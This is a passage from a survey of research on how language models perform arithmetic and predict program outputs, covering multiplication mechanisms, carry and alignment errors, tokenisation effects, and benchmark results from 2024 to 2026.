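The other network's training examples also included written steps at first, namely the partial products and their running sums. After each pass through the training data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and the answer remained. After 13 passes, the network answered all 1,000 test problems correctly without writing any steps. This method, called implicit chain of thought, comes from earlier work by Deng and colleagues.

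To see what the failed network was missing, take the researchers' own example, 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, and write them as a₀, a₁ and so on for the first factor and b₀, b₁ and so on for the second. Column k of the product collects all the products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from the column before:

column total = (sum of aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry

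The last digit of the column total goes into the answer, and the rest is the next carry. For the fourth digit from the right, the four products are 8 × 5, 3 × 1, 3 × 0 and 1 × 5, which add up to 48. Adding the carry of 1 from the previous column makes 49, so 9 goes into the answer and 4 is the next carry. The carry of 1 depends on six earlier products, so this digit depends on ten products of digits from different places in the input.

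The successful network spreads this work over positions and layers. As it processes the second factor, heads in the first layer each attend to one pair of digits and store information about their product in the hidden state at the current position. When the network later produces a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the products needed for that digit. For example, to produce the third digit, they retrieve two of the three products from the position of b₂ and one from the position of b₀. Using a probe, Bai and colleagues could also read the column totals from this network's hidden states much more accurately than from the failed network's.

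The failed network never developed this storage. When the researchers swapped a digit in the input, the scores for the middle digits of its answers did not change as they should. During training, the network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the other four. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, stopped falling even though those four digits were the only remaining source of error. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a set of weights that small adjustments no longer improve.

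They tested the diagnosis by giving a new two-layer network a second task during training. At every digit of the answer, a simple linear readout from two attention heads in the second layer had to predict the column total, and the researchers added its squared error to the usual loss:

total loss = loss on the answer's tokens + λ × error in the column totals

where λ sets the weight of the second term. This network reached 99% without ever seeing written steps. Two layers are therefore enough for products of this size, and what standard training lacked was a push towards computing and storing the intermediate values. The fix has limited use, because someone has to know which intermediate values a task needs.

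Bai and colleagues trained these small networks on a single task, and press reports blurred the difference between them and commercial chatbots. The paper mentions that large models such as GPT-4 failed at four-digit multiplication in earlier tests, but the researchers did not examine how those models work internally. Their finding that a larger network does no better holds only for the sizes they tried, and they cite a model with two billion parameters that reached 95% after fine-tuning.

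*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the explanation. It argues that the distant connections come from writing digits in a single line. In a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. One paper attributes the problem to the training signal and the other to the layout, rather than to multiplication itself. But a language model receives its input as a line of tokens, so it has to connect distant digits or write out its steps.

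### Meaningless tokens that improve answers

If a network can store intermediate results at earlier positions, extra positions might help even when the text there means nothing. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested this on 907 fairly easy competition problems. The models had to give a number immediately, without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% when given only the question and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed it. It also solved 51% when the question was followed by 300 words of lorem ipsum, a dummy text, and when the prompt contained five copies of the problem.

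The gain was larger on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. Opus 4.5 improved from 47% to 59% with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, and to 60% with ten copies of the problem. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no significant improvement on these expressions. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 53% to 68% with repeated problems but fell to 32% with filler.

Filler lengthens the prompt, which adds positions but no sequential steps. A model might use the extra positions to hold partial results, as the small multiplication network did, but Greenblatt did not inspect the models' hidden states, so this is a guess. It is also unclear whether filler helps with anything besides arithmetic, because most of the competition problems involve arithmetic.

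Filler helps much less than writing out the steps. When Greenblatt let Opus 4.5 reason in writing for up to 12,000 tokens, it solved 90.6% of the same competition problems.

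## Tests of arithmetic without a calculator

By October 2026, the best commercial models could multiply two 20-digit numbers without a tool if they could reason in writing first, but they still made errors on sums of several hundred digits. These results come from 220 problems on which Mohsenvand compared Sketchpad with ten other models. The problems included 20 sums at each of five lengths, from 10 to 1,000 digits, and 20 products at each of six lengths, with factors of 2 to 20 digits. The large models ran with high reasoning settings and could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, including reasoning. The table gives correct answers out of 20 for the harder lengths, and the total for all 220 problems.

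| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 15 digits | Products, 20 digits | All 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 199 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 20 | 7 | 168 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 156 |
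| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 152 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 3 | 149 |

Each model had one attempt per problem, and Mohsenvand warns that a difference of a few problems is within sampling variation, so scores of 217 and 216 don't show which model is better. Gemini 4 Argon scored lower mostly because it reached the token limit in nine of its 13 errors. It made four other errors, about as many as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made.

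The seven errors from those two models were all silent, and the wrong answers differed from the true sum in 1 to 637 digits. One wrong digit suggests a mistake in a single column. When hundreds are wrong, the model more likely skipped or repeated a digit, which shifts a long stretch of the answer.

The five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, mostly failed by running out of tokens. For a 1,000-digit sum, the limit allows about 33 tokens per column, which is enough to work through the columns once but perhaps not to check them. A higher limit might therefore have turned some of these failures into correct answers. Gemma 4 31B was the exception, with finished wrong answers in 46 of its 64 errors. gpt-oss-120b scored lower but gave at most three finished wrong answers, so a user would have had more need to check Gemma's finished answers, despite its higher score.

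### Long sums with only the answer written out

The results were much worse when a team at Google asked models for only the sum, using the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026, *AI-rithmetic*). The team tested older models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 sums of two random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model without a code tool, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The scoring was lenient, since a reply that gave two different numbers counted as correct if either was right.

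Newer models are only part of the reason for the gap between the two studies. Mohsenvand's prompt left room for written working, whereas Bie and colleagues asked for a bare answer. (The instruction governs only the visible reply, so a model with hidden reasoning could still have used it.)

Most of the errors fell into two types. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 = 679,011, but if the second number shifts one place to the right, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum with a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

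A close-carry error is a missing or extra carry from a column whose total, including any carry it receives, is 9 or 10. These totals are borderline because a column passes on a carry only when its total is 10 or more. In 11 + 19, the units digits add up to 10, so an answer in the twenties is missing the carry. In 10 + 19, they add up to 9, so an answer in the thirties has an extra carry. Bie and colleagues looked only at the first wrong digit from the left and checked whether a close-carry error would explain it.

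Misalignment and close-carry errors together accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The lowest share was 55.6%, for Gemma 3 27B. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced "runaway" answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct sum and sometimes ran to thousands of digits.

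These labels describe only the answers, and a missing carry in an answer does not mean that the network was adding column by column.

### Why borderline carries go wrong

A model that writes only the answer has to begin with the leftmost digit, but carries move from right to left. In 44,445 + 55,556, the units add up to 11, which produces a carry. Every other column contains a 4 and a 5, which add up to 9, or 10 with a carry, so the carry reaches the front and the answer is 100,001. If the first number were 44,443, the units would add up to 9, no column would carry, and the answer would be 99,999. Whether the model should start with a 1 or a 9 therefore depends on the last digit of each number.

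*The Shape of Addition* (2026) relates such errors to a quantity called carry potential. To find the carry that enters a position, take the digit sum of the nearest column to its right and divide it by 10, divide the next column's by 100, and so on, and add up the results. The whole-number part is the carry. At the front of 44,445 + 55,556 this gives

0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 + 0.0009 + 0.00011 = 1.00001

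so the carry is 1. With 44,443 the total is 0.99999 and the carry is 0. The paper's hypothesis is that the network works with a noisy version of this quantity, so it goes wrong when the true value is close to a whole number. Errors did cluster there in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and also in a small transformer that had trained only on addition and had not yet fully learned it.

Limited lookahead could also explain part of the pattern. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which models predicted carries by looking only one digit ahead. This is enough when the digits in the next column add up to 8 or less, which never produces a carry, or to 10 or more, which always does. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on columns further to the right. About half of all close carries are of this kind. In the rest, the digits add up to 8 or 10, so one digit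 of lookahead is enough and errors need another cause, such as noise.

Close carries are common. In a long random sum, about half the columns receive a carry. Two random digits add up to 9 in 10% of cases, to 8 in 9% and to 10 in another 9%. A column's total is therefore 9 with a probability of

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 9% = 9.5%

and the same calculation gives 9.5% for a total of 10. About 19% of columns are close carries. Bie and colleagues put the figure at roughly 20%.

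They then tested whether a model's errors on close carries are independent. If they are, a model that errs on each close carry with probability p and never errs elsewhere gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)^n, the same compounding as in the horizon formula. A 50-digit sum has about 9.5 close carries, so a 1% error rate on each gives 0.99^9.5, or roughly 91% accuracy. Accuracy falls to about 83% at 100 digits and 15% at 1,000 digits.

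For the test, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and set each model's p to match its overall error rate on them. They counted how many close carries the model handled correctly before it got one wrong. The counts often followed the predicted distribution closely, most of all for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer errors at the last close carry than the formula predicts, which fits their generally better accuracy on the rightmost digits.

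GPT-6.1 Sol solved 19 of 20 thousand-digit sums, which would imply a slip rate of about 0.03% under the same formula. This is only a rough estimate, because a model that writes out its reasoning can work from the right and compute each carry before using it.

### When written steps help

Letting a model write out steps doesn't guarantee a better answer. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model underlying Sketchpad, solved 23 of Mohsenvand's 220 problems without written reasoning but only three with it. In all 217 failures with reasoning, it ran out of tokens.

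Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, examined whether training changes how much writing out the steps helps. Dalton tested three published versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B, each released after a successive stage of training: training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Each version added two-, four- and six-digit numbers and was asked for either the answer alone or the steps and then the answer.

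Only the last version did significantly better with written steps, gaining 6.2 percentage points, but its gain was not significantly different from the earliest version's. The comparison leaves out problems on which either reply failed to finish within 2,048 tokens. Excluding them favours written reasoning, since the last version often failed to stop on six-digit sums.

Dalton then had each version answer after reading steps that another version had written. All three were more accurate with the last version's steps than with the earlier versions' steps. Given the same steps, they did about equally well. The later training seems to have improved how the model writes its steps more than how it uses them.

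### How tokens affect alignment

Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, especially when the numbers were long. It could therefore add longer numbers more accurately than slightly shorter ones. Its tokeniser splits a string of digits into groups of three from the left, and any remaining one or two digits go in the last token. A 48-digit number fills 16 tokens exactly, while a 49-digit number needs another token for its last digit.

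The sizes of the shifts also suggest that tokenisation contributes to these errors. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned two numbers, the most common shift was three places, the length of one full token. For the Gemini models and Gemma 3, which appear to read digits singly, it was one place. Claude's token length can be inferred without a published tokeniser, because the count from Anthropic's token-counting service rises by one for every three digits.

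However, models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall than models that use three-digit tokens. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help keep numbers aligned, and that the trouble with three-digit tokens comes from mixing tokens of different lengths.

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gave earlier evidence that the grouping of digits matters. Without commas, the tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. With commas, the groups were 1, 234 and 567, which correspond to millions, thousands and units. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on addition from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. The sums were the same, so much of the apparent inability to add came from how the tokeniser split the numbers.

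### Small models and immediate products

The explanation for addition errors does not fully apply to multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from two one-digit numbers to a three-digit number times a four-digit number. Each prompt contained only the problem and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens. The best model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 60.8% right, and Llama-3.2-3B got 25.0%.

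More carries meant lower accuracy for nearly every size of problem. But Bolton and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B's errors in multiplying two-digit numbers did not cluster where carry potential was near a whole number. The noise model from addition fitted the data worse than a flat line. They suspect that the steps of multiplication are too entangled for the pattern to appear. A column in a sum of two numbers can carry only 0 or 1, whereas the tens column of 99 × 99 totals 170 and carries 17.

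When Qwen3.5-2B got a multiplication wrong, its answer was off by 1.1% on average, so a reader who checks such an answer with a rough estimate will usually miss the error.

In the tens column, 92.7% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, compared with about 44% by chance. This would fit the period-2 waves that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL, but Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the models. The effect was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent from Llama and Gemma, so it can't be a general feature of how language models multiply. It doesn't go with higher accuracy either, since Qwen3.5-2B scored 56.4% overall, below the smaller model in its family. In the highest columns, most wrong digits were instead off by one, as in addition.

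### Numbers as words, images and sound

A model may also misread or mishear the numbers when people photograph homework or read numbers aloud. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, separated these errors from calculation errors by presenting the same multiplication problems as numerals, number words, images of either and, for some models, audio. On matching tests that asked only what the numbers were, the models were more than 99% accurate in every form, even where they often got the product wrong.

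The size of the calculation mattered far more than its form. Balter and colleagues measured size by arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of non-zero digits. The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16. If neither factor contains a zero, the load is 64 for two four-digit numbers and 100 for two five-digit numbers. A zero lowers the load because it removes partial products. The table shows the load at which each model's fitted accuracy falls to 50%.

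| Model | Numerals, text | Words, text | Numerals, image | Words, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 74.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 61.9 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.9 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 52.6 |

Products of two four-digit numbers are close to the limit for most of these models. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 had the most difficulty with pictures of number words, while the form of the problem made almost no difference for the other two. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did no worse with audio, where its threshold was 54.0.

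Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to a load of 100, so Balter and colleagues tested it at higher loads. It began to fail at around 360, the load of products such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models and took over an hour for each form of input, while the others took minutes. Much of its advantage may therefore come from writing out longer working.

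Teaching a model one fixed method of multiplication made it less accurate. Balter and colleagues trained small add-on sets of weights for two Qwen models, each on about 1,000 worked examples of one method: column multiplication, splitting a factor into parts, or rounding and correcting. In 432 comparisons of the smaller model's answers with and without this training, one wrong answer became right and 113 right answers became wrong. For the larger model, the figures were four and 117. The answers that became wrong often lacked a partial product. Training on the general format of worked steps, without any particular method, also made many more answers wrong than right, so the choice of method can't be the whole cause.

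### Base 7 and repeated attempts

Arithmetic in an unfamiliar number base tests whether a model can follow the rules when the familiar results don't apply. In base 7, each place is worth seven times the one to its right, and a column carries when it reaches seven. The digits 36 + 25 give 61 in base 10 but 64 in base 7, because 6 + 5 is eleven, or one seven and four left over. The procedure is otherwise the same, but a model's training data will contain far fewer examples of it.

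In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reasoning models on addition and multiplication in base 10 and base 7, with numbers of one to ten digits. Each model made 32 attempts at each of 50 problems for every combination of base, operation and length. In base-10 addition, every model solved every problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, an average of 40% of the problems remained unsolved after all 32 attempts. For the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the unsolved share rose from 6% of three-digit base-7 products to 74% of four-digit ones.

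*The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* reports that language models do arithmetic more accurately when numbers are written in scripts and formats that are common in training data. A model that used one general procedure for every notation should not depend this much on how familiar the notation is.

First-attempt accuracy is a poor predictor of how much repeated attempts help. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 model solved 8% of three-digit base-7 sums at the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts, but it never solved a base-7 product of seven or more digits. A model with 14 billion parameters solved 14% of six-digit products at the first attempt and 84% within 32. With a 14% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved about 99% of them. The shortfall suggests that some problems are much harder for it than others, although the 14% figure is imprecise because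 it is based on 50 problems.

A problem counts as solved here if any of the 32 answers is correct. Someone who needs the product still has to work out which answer is correct, and a majority vote will fail if the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one.

### Change from 2025 to 2026

Anand's informal test, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), gives a rough idea of how quickly language models have improved at multiplication. Each model calculates seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models solved six of the seven, 16 models including the latest from Google, Anthropic and Meta solved four, and no model solved the last. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Among other new models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30 right and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10.

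Seven products are a very small sample, and Anand did not rerun the older models. The hardest test in the earlier round, in 2025, was also faulty. The correct product has 18 digits, more than JavaScript's ordinary number format can hold exactly, so the test program rounded the value it expected and may have marked correct answers wrong.

### Everyday calculations

Most people who ask a chatbot to calculate something describe a situation and let the model choose the formula. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues) tested models on 500 such questions in October 2025, from areas including finance, health, physics and statistics. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% correctly, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%.

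These scores may reflect some tool use, because the researchers used the companies' ordinary chat interfaces, where a model may be able to run code. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, a website of online calculators, and they took the correct answers from its software. An answer counted only if it matched the calculator's displayed result after rounding. All five models have since been superseded.

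The kinds of error are more informative than the totals. On average, the five systems got about 46 questions in 100 wrong:

| Kind of error | Share of all errors | Per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding or precision | 34.7% | about 16 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 33.4% | about 15 |
| Wrong formula or method | 13.4% | about 6 |
| Wrong assumption | 11.8% | about 5 |
| Other, such as misread inputs | 6.7% | about 3 |

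One question asked for the balance after 18 months on a deposit of $50,000 at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The correct answer is $53,892.27. DeepSeek V3.2 answered $53,890.45, which the researchers classed as a rounding error, and ChatGPT-5 answered $53,908.65, which they classed as wrong arithmetic. DeepSeek's answer is less than $2 off, which is close enough for a savings plan, though not for a bank statement. Counting every such answer as wrong understates how useful the systems would be for many everyday purposes.

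The systems scored highest in mathematics and unit conversion (59.9% to 83.0%) and much lower in physics (26.6% to 43.8%). Physics questions often require the model to choose a formula and look up or assume a constant before calculating. Wrong formulas and assumptions made up a quarter of all errors, and a calculator would not have prevented them.

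## Tests of predicting what a program will do

The steps a program runs depend on its input, whereas column addition follows the same steps whatever the digits are. In a program, a condition may skip a line, a loop may run five times or a thousand, and a bad input may stop execution halfway. To predict what a program will do, a model therefore has to pick the right next step as well as calculate it correctly.

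In an output-prediction test, the model is given a program and an input and must state the exact output without running the program. For example, if a function writes its input twice, then adds a "b" in front and an "a" behind, the input "hi" gives "bhihia". Researchers get the correct answer by running the program, so these problems are easy to produce and mark.

The standard benchmark is CRUXEval, which Gu and colleagues published in 2024. It has 800 Python functions written by a language model, each 3 to 13 lines long and paired with one input. Leading models score close to the maximum. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, measured 99.2% accuracy for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which date from late 2025.

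Most software is more complicated than these functions. In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 problems from older benchmarks and popular Python projects. They sorted the problems into a simpler half and a more complex half using nine measures, such as how deeply the code nests loops and conditions and how often it calls outside libraries. No problem from the older benchmarks, including CRUXEval, was in the more complex half. They then tested five reasoning models and five counterparts with little or no reasoning on a sample of 500 problems. On average, the models correctly predicted 72.3% of outputs in the simpler half and 36.1% in the more complex half.

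### Short runs, long runs and checkpoints

CRUXEval requires a model to predict only a program's final output, usually after a short run. The benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026 requires more. It contains 400 cases from 371 programs in Python and C++. Most of the programs are solutions to competition problems, 30 are textbook algorithms, and one is a software library routine that supplies 30 cases with different inputs.

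Each case has four questions. Two ask for the program's final output, first on an input that takes few steps and then on one that takes many. The other two reuse the second input and ask for the values of certain variables, once at a checkpoint partway through a loop and once right after the loop ends.

One of the programs reads a string of 0s and 1s from left to right. It keeps two counts, here called a and b, and a running total, all of which start at zero. When it reads a 0, the new a is 1 and the new b is the sum of the old a and b. When it reads a 1, the new a is the old b, and the new b is the old a plus 1. Either way, it then adds the new b to the total. The short input is 00110:

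| Character | New a | New b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9.

The long input is 01 repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times. At the checkpoint, after 501 characters, the total is 63,250 and b is 500. At the end, the total is 251,502 and b is 2. A model could write out all 1,002 rows, or it could infer from the first few that every 1 adds 2 to the total, while the 0s add 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The total after k repetitions of 01 is therefore k × (k + 1), so a model that finds this rule can get the final total with one multiplication, 501 × 502.

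The table gives the percentage of correct answers to each of the four questions across all programs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" again means the provider's minimal setting.

| Model and reasoning setting | Short input, output | Long input, output | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
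| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With high reasoning, the four models' scores are within 11 points of each other on short inputs but spread over 49 points on the values inside the loop. A test with only short inputs would make Qwen3.8-27B look almost as good as GPT-5.6 Sol.

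The program's text is the same for the short and the long input, so the two answers can be compared as a pair. Among 2,397 such pairs for the Python programs, the answer was right for the short input and wrong for the long one in 528, and the reverse was true in 147. With high reasoning, the counts were 339 and 26.

Chen and colleagues warn that these gaps may have causes other than a longer run. A different input can also make the program take other branches, produce larger numbers and lengthen the answer. The checkpoint questions add code to the program and ask for several values in a fixed format, and every value must be right. Small errors that build up over many steps would produce such gaps, but so could any of these other changes.

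They also tested whether errors increased with the amount of data a program holds, summed over all its steps. They found no evidence of this after adjusting for the kind of question, the model setting, the number of steps and the largest amount of data held at once. Cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through the code, did not consistently predict errors either.

Spiess and colleagues used CRUXEval's much shorter functions and counted the decisions in each run, such as whether to take a branch or repeat a loop. The average accuracy of 14 models, most of them small, fell from 58.5% on runs with at most one decision to 33.7% on runs with more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy showed no such decline.

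Every model failed almost all the questions about the library routine, which implements network simplex, a method for finding the cheapest way to send goods through a network of links. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered six of the routine's 120 questions correctly and none of the 60 about checkpoints. The other six settings produced no correct answers. Answers had to match byte for byte, but ignoring stray spaces at either end would have made only five more answers correct across all settings.

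This one routine supplies 30 of the 400 cases, so it also lowers the overall scores. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol's two checkpoint scores would be about 71% and 69%. A single routine can't represent library code in general, and because nearly all the answers for this one were wrong, they give little information about what caused the errors.

Supplying a rule did not help much. In a small pilot with 12 difficult programs, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct statement about how the program's values develop, such as a recurrence. When the model had to return only the output, it got 26 of 36 answers right with the statement and 24 without it. When it also had to give a rationale, it got 24 right either way. In some rationales, the model repeated the rule correctly but then made mistakes in arithmetic, tracking values or copying.

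### Room to write out the steps

On the same benchmark, turning reasoning off lowered overall accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, fell from 63.8% to 8.6%. But Liu and colleagues found a small difference on their real-world problems, where the older DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly predicted 57.0% of outputs with reasoning and 54.8% without.

The prompts probably account for much of this contrast. Chen and colleagues asked for the exact output in a fixed format, which left the model little room to work through the program. Liu and colleagues' prompt included a worked example and told the model to go through the program step by step, so a model with its reasoning setting off could still reason in its visible reply. The studies also used different models and programs, which may have contributed to the contrast.

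### What happens when the input changes

Models may have seen a published benchmark and its answers during training. Hasanov, Hassan and colleagues (2026) note in *The Path Not Taken* that tests tied to specific inputs are prone to this problem. Their benchmark adds the reverse task of working out how to change an input so that the program behaves in a specified way.

For each of 684 CRUXEval programs, Spiess and colleagues generated ten new inputs by altering the original input according to its type, then ran the program to get the correct outputs. They used the original CRUXEval prompt and left the commercial models at their default settings. The table gives percentages, and its last column counts a program only if the model predicted the correct output for all its inputs.

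| Model | Published inputs | Altered inputs | Programs with every input right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 |

If GPT-5.2's errors had been spread evenly over the programs, it would have gotten all ten altered inputs right for only about 10% of programs, since 0.796^10 is about 0.10. It did so for 56%, which means that its errors were concentrated in certain programs.

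Spiess and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as brittle, but its drop to 80% is little evidence of how it would do if it reasoned first. The model's default reasoning effort is "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, and the CRUXEval prompt tells it to give no extra information. With that default and prompt, GPT-5.2 had to answer more or less at once.

The default reasoning settings may also explain why the much smaller GPT-5 Nano beat GPT-5.2 on the altered inputs. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* gives medium as the default reasoning effort for GPT-5. If Nano has the same default, it reasoned before answering and GPT-5.2 did not. Spiess and colleagues found the result surprising and suggested instead that storing Nano's weights at lower precision might have made it more robust.

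GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the published inputs without reasoning. New inputs lowered its score, but three other small changes lowered it by about as much. It scored 76% when the researchers renamed the variables, and 76% when they rewrote the code without changing what it does. When they changed only the prompt, it scored 76.2% on the original programs and inputs and 76.0% on the altered inputs.

The new prompt's instruction to watch for errors and data types led the model to predict a crash in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, which explains only a small part of the drop. A score that depends on the exact published wording suggests that GPT-5.2 had learned some of the benchmark's answers in training, although the study does not establish this. If so, its accuracy in predicting the output of such functions without reasoning is better estimated at 76% to 80% than at 99%.

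Gemini 3 Pro kept 98.4% when variables were renamed and 95.8% when the code was rewritten, so its high score on CRUXEval can't come mainly from remembering the published answers.

### Inputs that make a program fail

Some of the altered inputs made the programs fail with an exception, Python's term for an error that stops a program. For example, asking for the fifth item in a list of three raises an IndexError. Spiess and colleagues set aside 834 of these inputs and asked the three commercial models what would happen. A reply counted as correct if it named the right exception, gave its message or described it recognisably.

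| Model | Original prompt | Prompt that mentions exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 72.0% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 80.6% |

The original CRUXEval prompt asks the model to fill in an output value and does not mention exceptions. The second prompt added one sentence about exceptions and one example. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro improved so much with it that, for most of their original errors, they must have been able to work out that the program would fail. They had apparently given a value because the original prompt asked for one.

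The original prompt is closer to the situation of a developer looking for a bug, who may not know that the program will crash and so may not think to ask. With this prompt, results varied widely between kinds of exception. All three models did well when a program looked up a missing dictionary entry, scoring 83% to 98%. They did much worse on the most common exception, the TypeError, which occurs when an operation receives the wrong kind of data. GPT-5 Nano identified 56% of these, Gemini 3 Pro 28% and GPT-5.2 5%.

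The researchers also counted a run as a failure if it took more than five seconds, and they confirmed by hand that the programs that exceeded this limit contained endless loops. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 64% of these cases, GPT-5 Nano 28% and GPT-5.2 none.

A prompt that mentions both exceptions and data types gave the best results on failing programs, but it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on the other inputs from 81.4% to 76.0%. The other two models did not lose accuracy.

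### Errors in the written steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can look for the first step that differs from the program's actual run. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues did this in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) for four older reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They used 427 programs from two collections of programming problems, each with five ordinary inputs, five extreme ones and two invalid ones. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the collection and the kind of input.

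The models made almost twice as many errors on extreme inputs as on ordinary ones. One extreme input was a string with 100 pairs of brackets inside another pair. The program processes each bracket in the same simple way, but a model has to keep count.

The researchers manually reviewed the failed reasoning and sorted the errors into nine types. The shares below are based on about 1,400 errors on ordinary and extreme inputs.

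| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 48% | Gives 9 for 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2, which is 8 |
| Position in a list or loop | 9% | Counts from −11 up to −1 in a loop that never starts |
| Wrong final report | 8% | Works out "aaayyyaba" but reports "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipped statement | 8% | Leaves out updates to a value inside a loop |
| Unchecked assumption | 7% | Treats 2,639 as prime, though it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
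| Misread input | 7% | Gets the length of a string wrong |
| Wrong branch or loop condition | 6% | Takes two different characters to be equal |
| Built-in function | 4% | Gives a wrong result for a standard hash function |
| Invention | 2% | Makes up large numbers after the 28th term |

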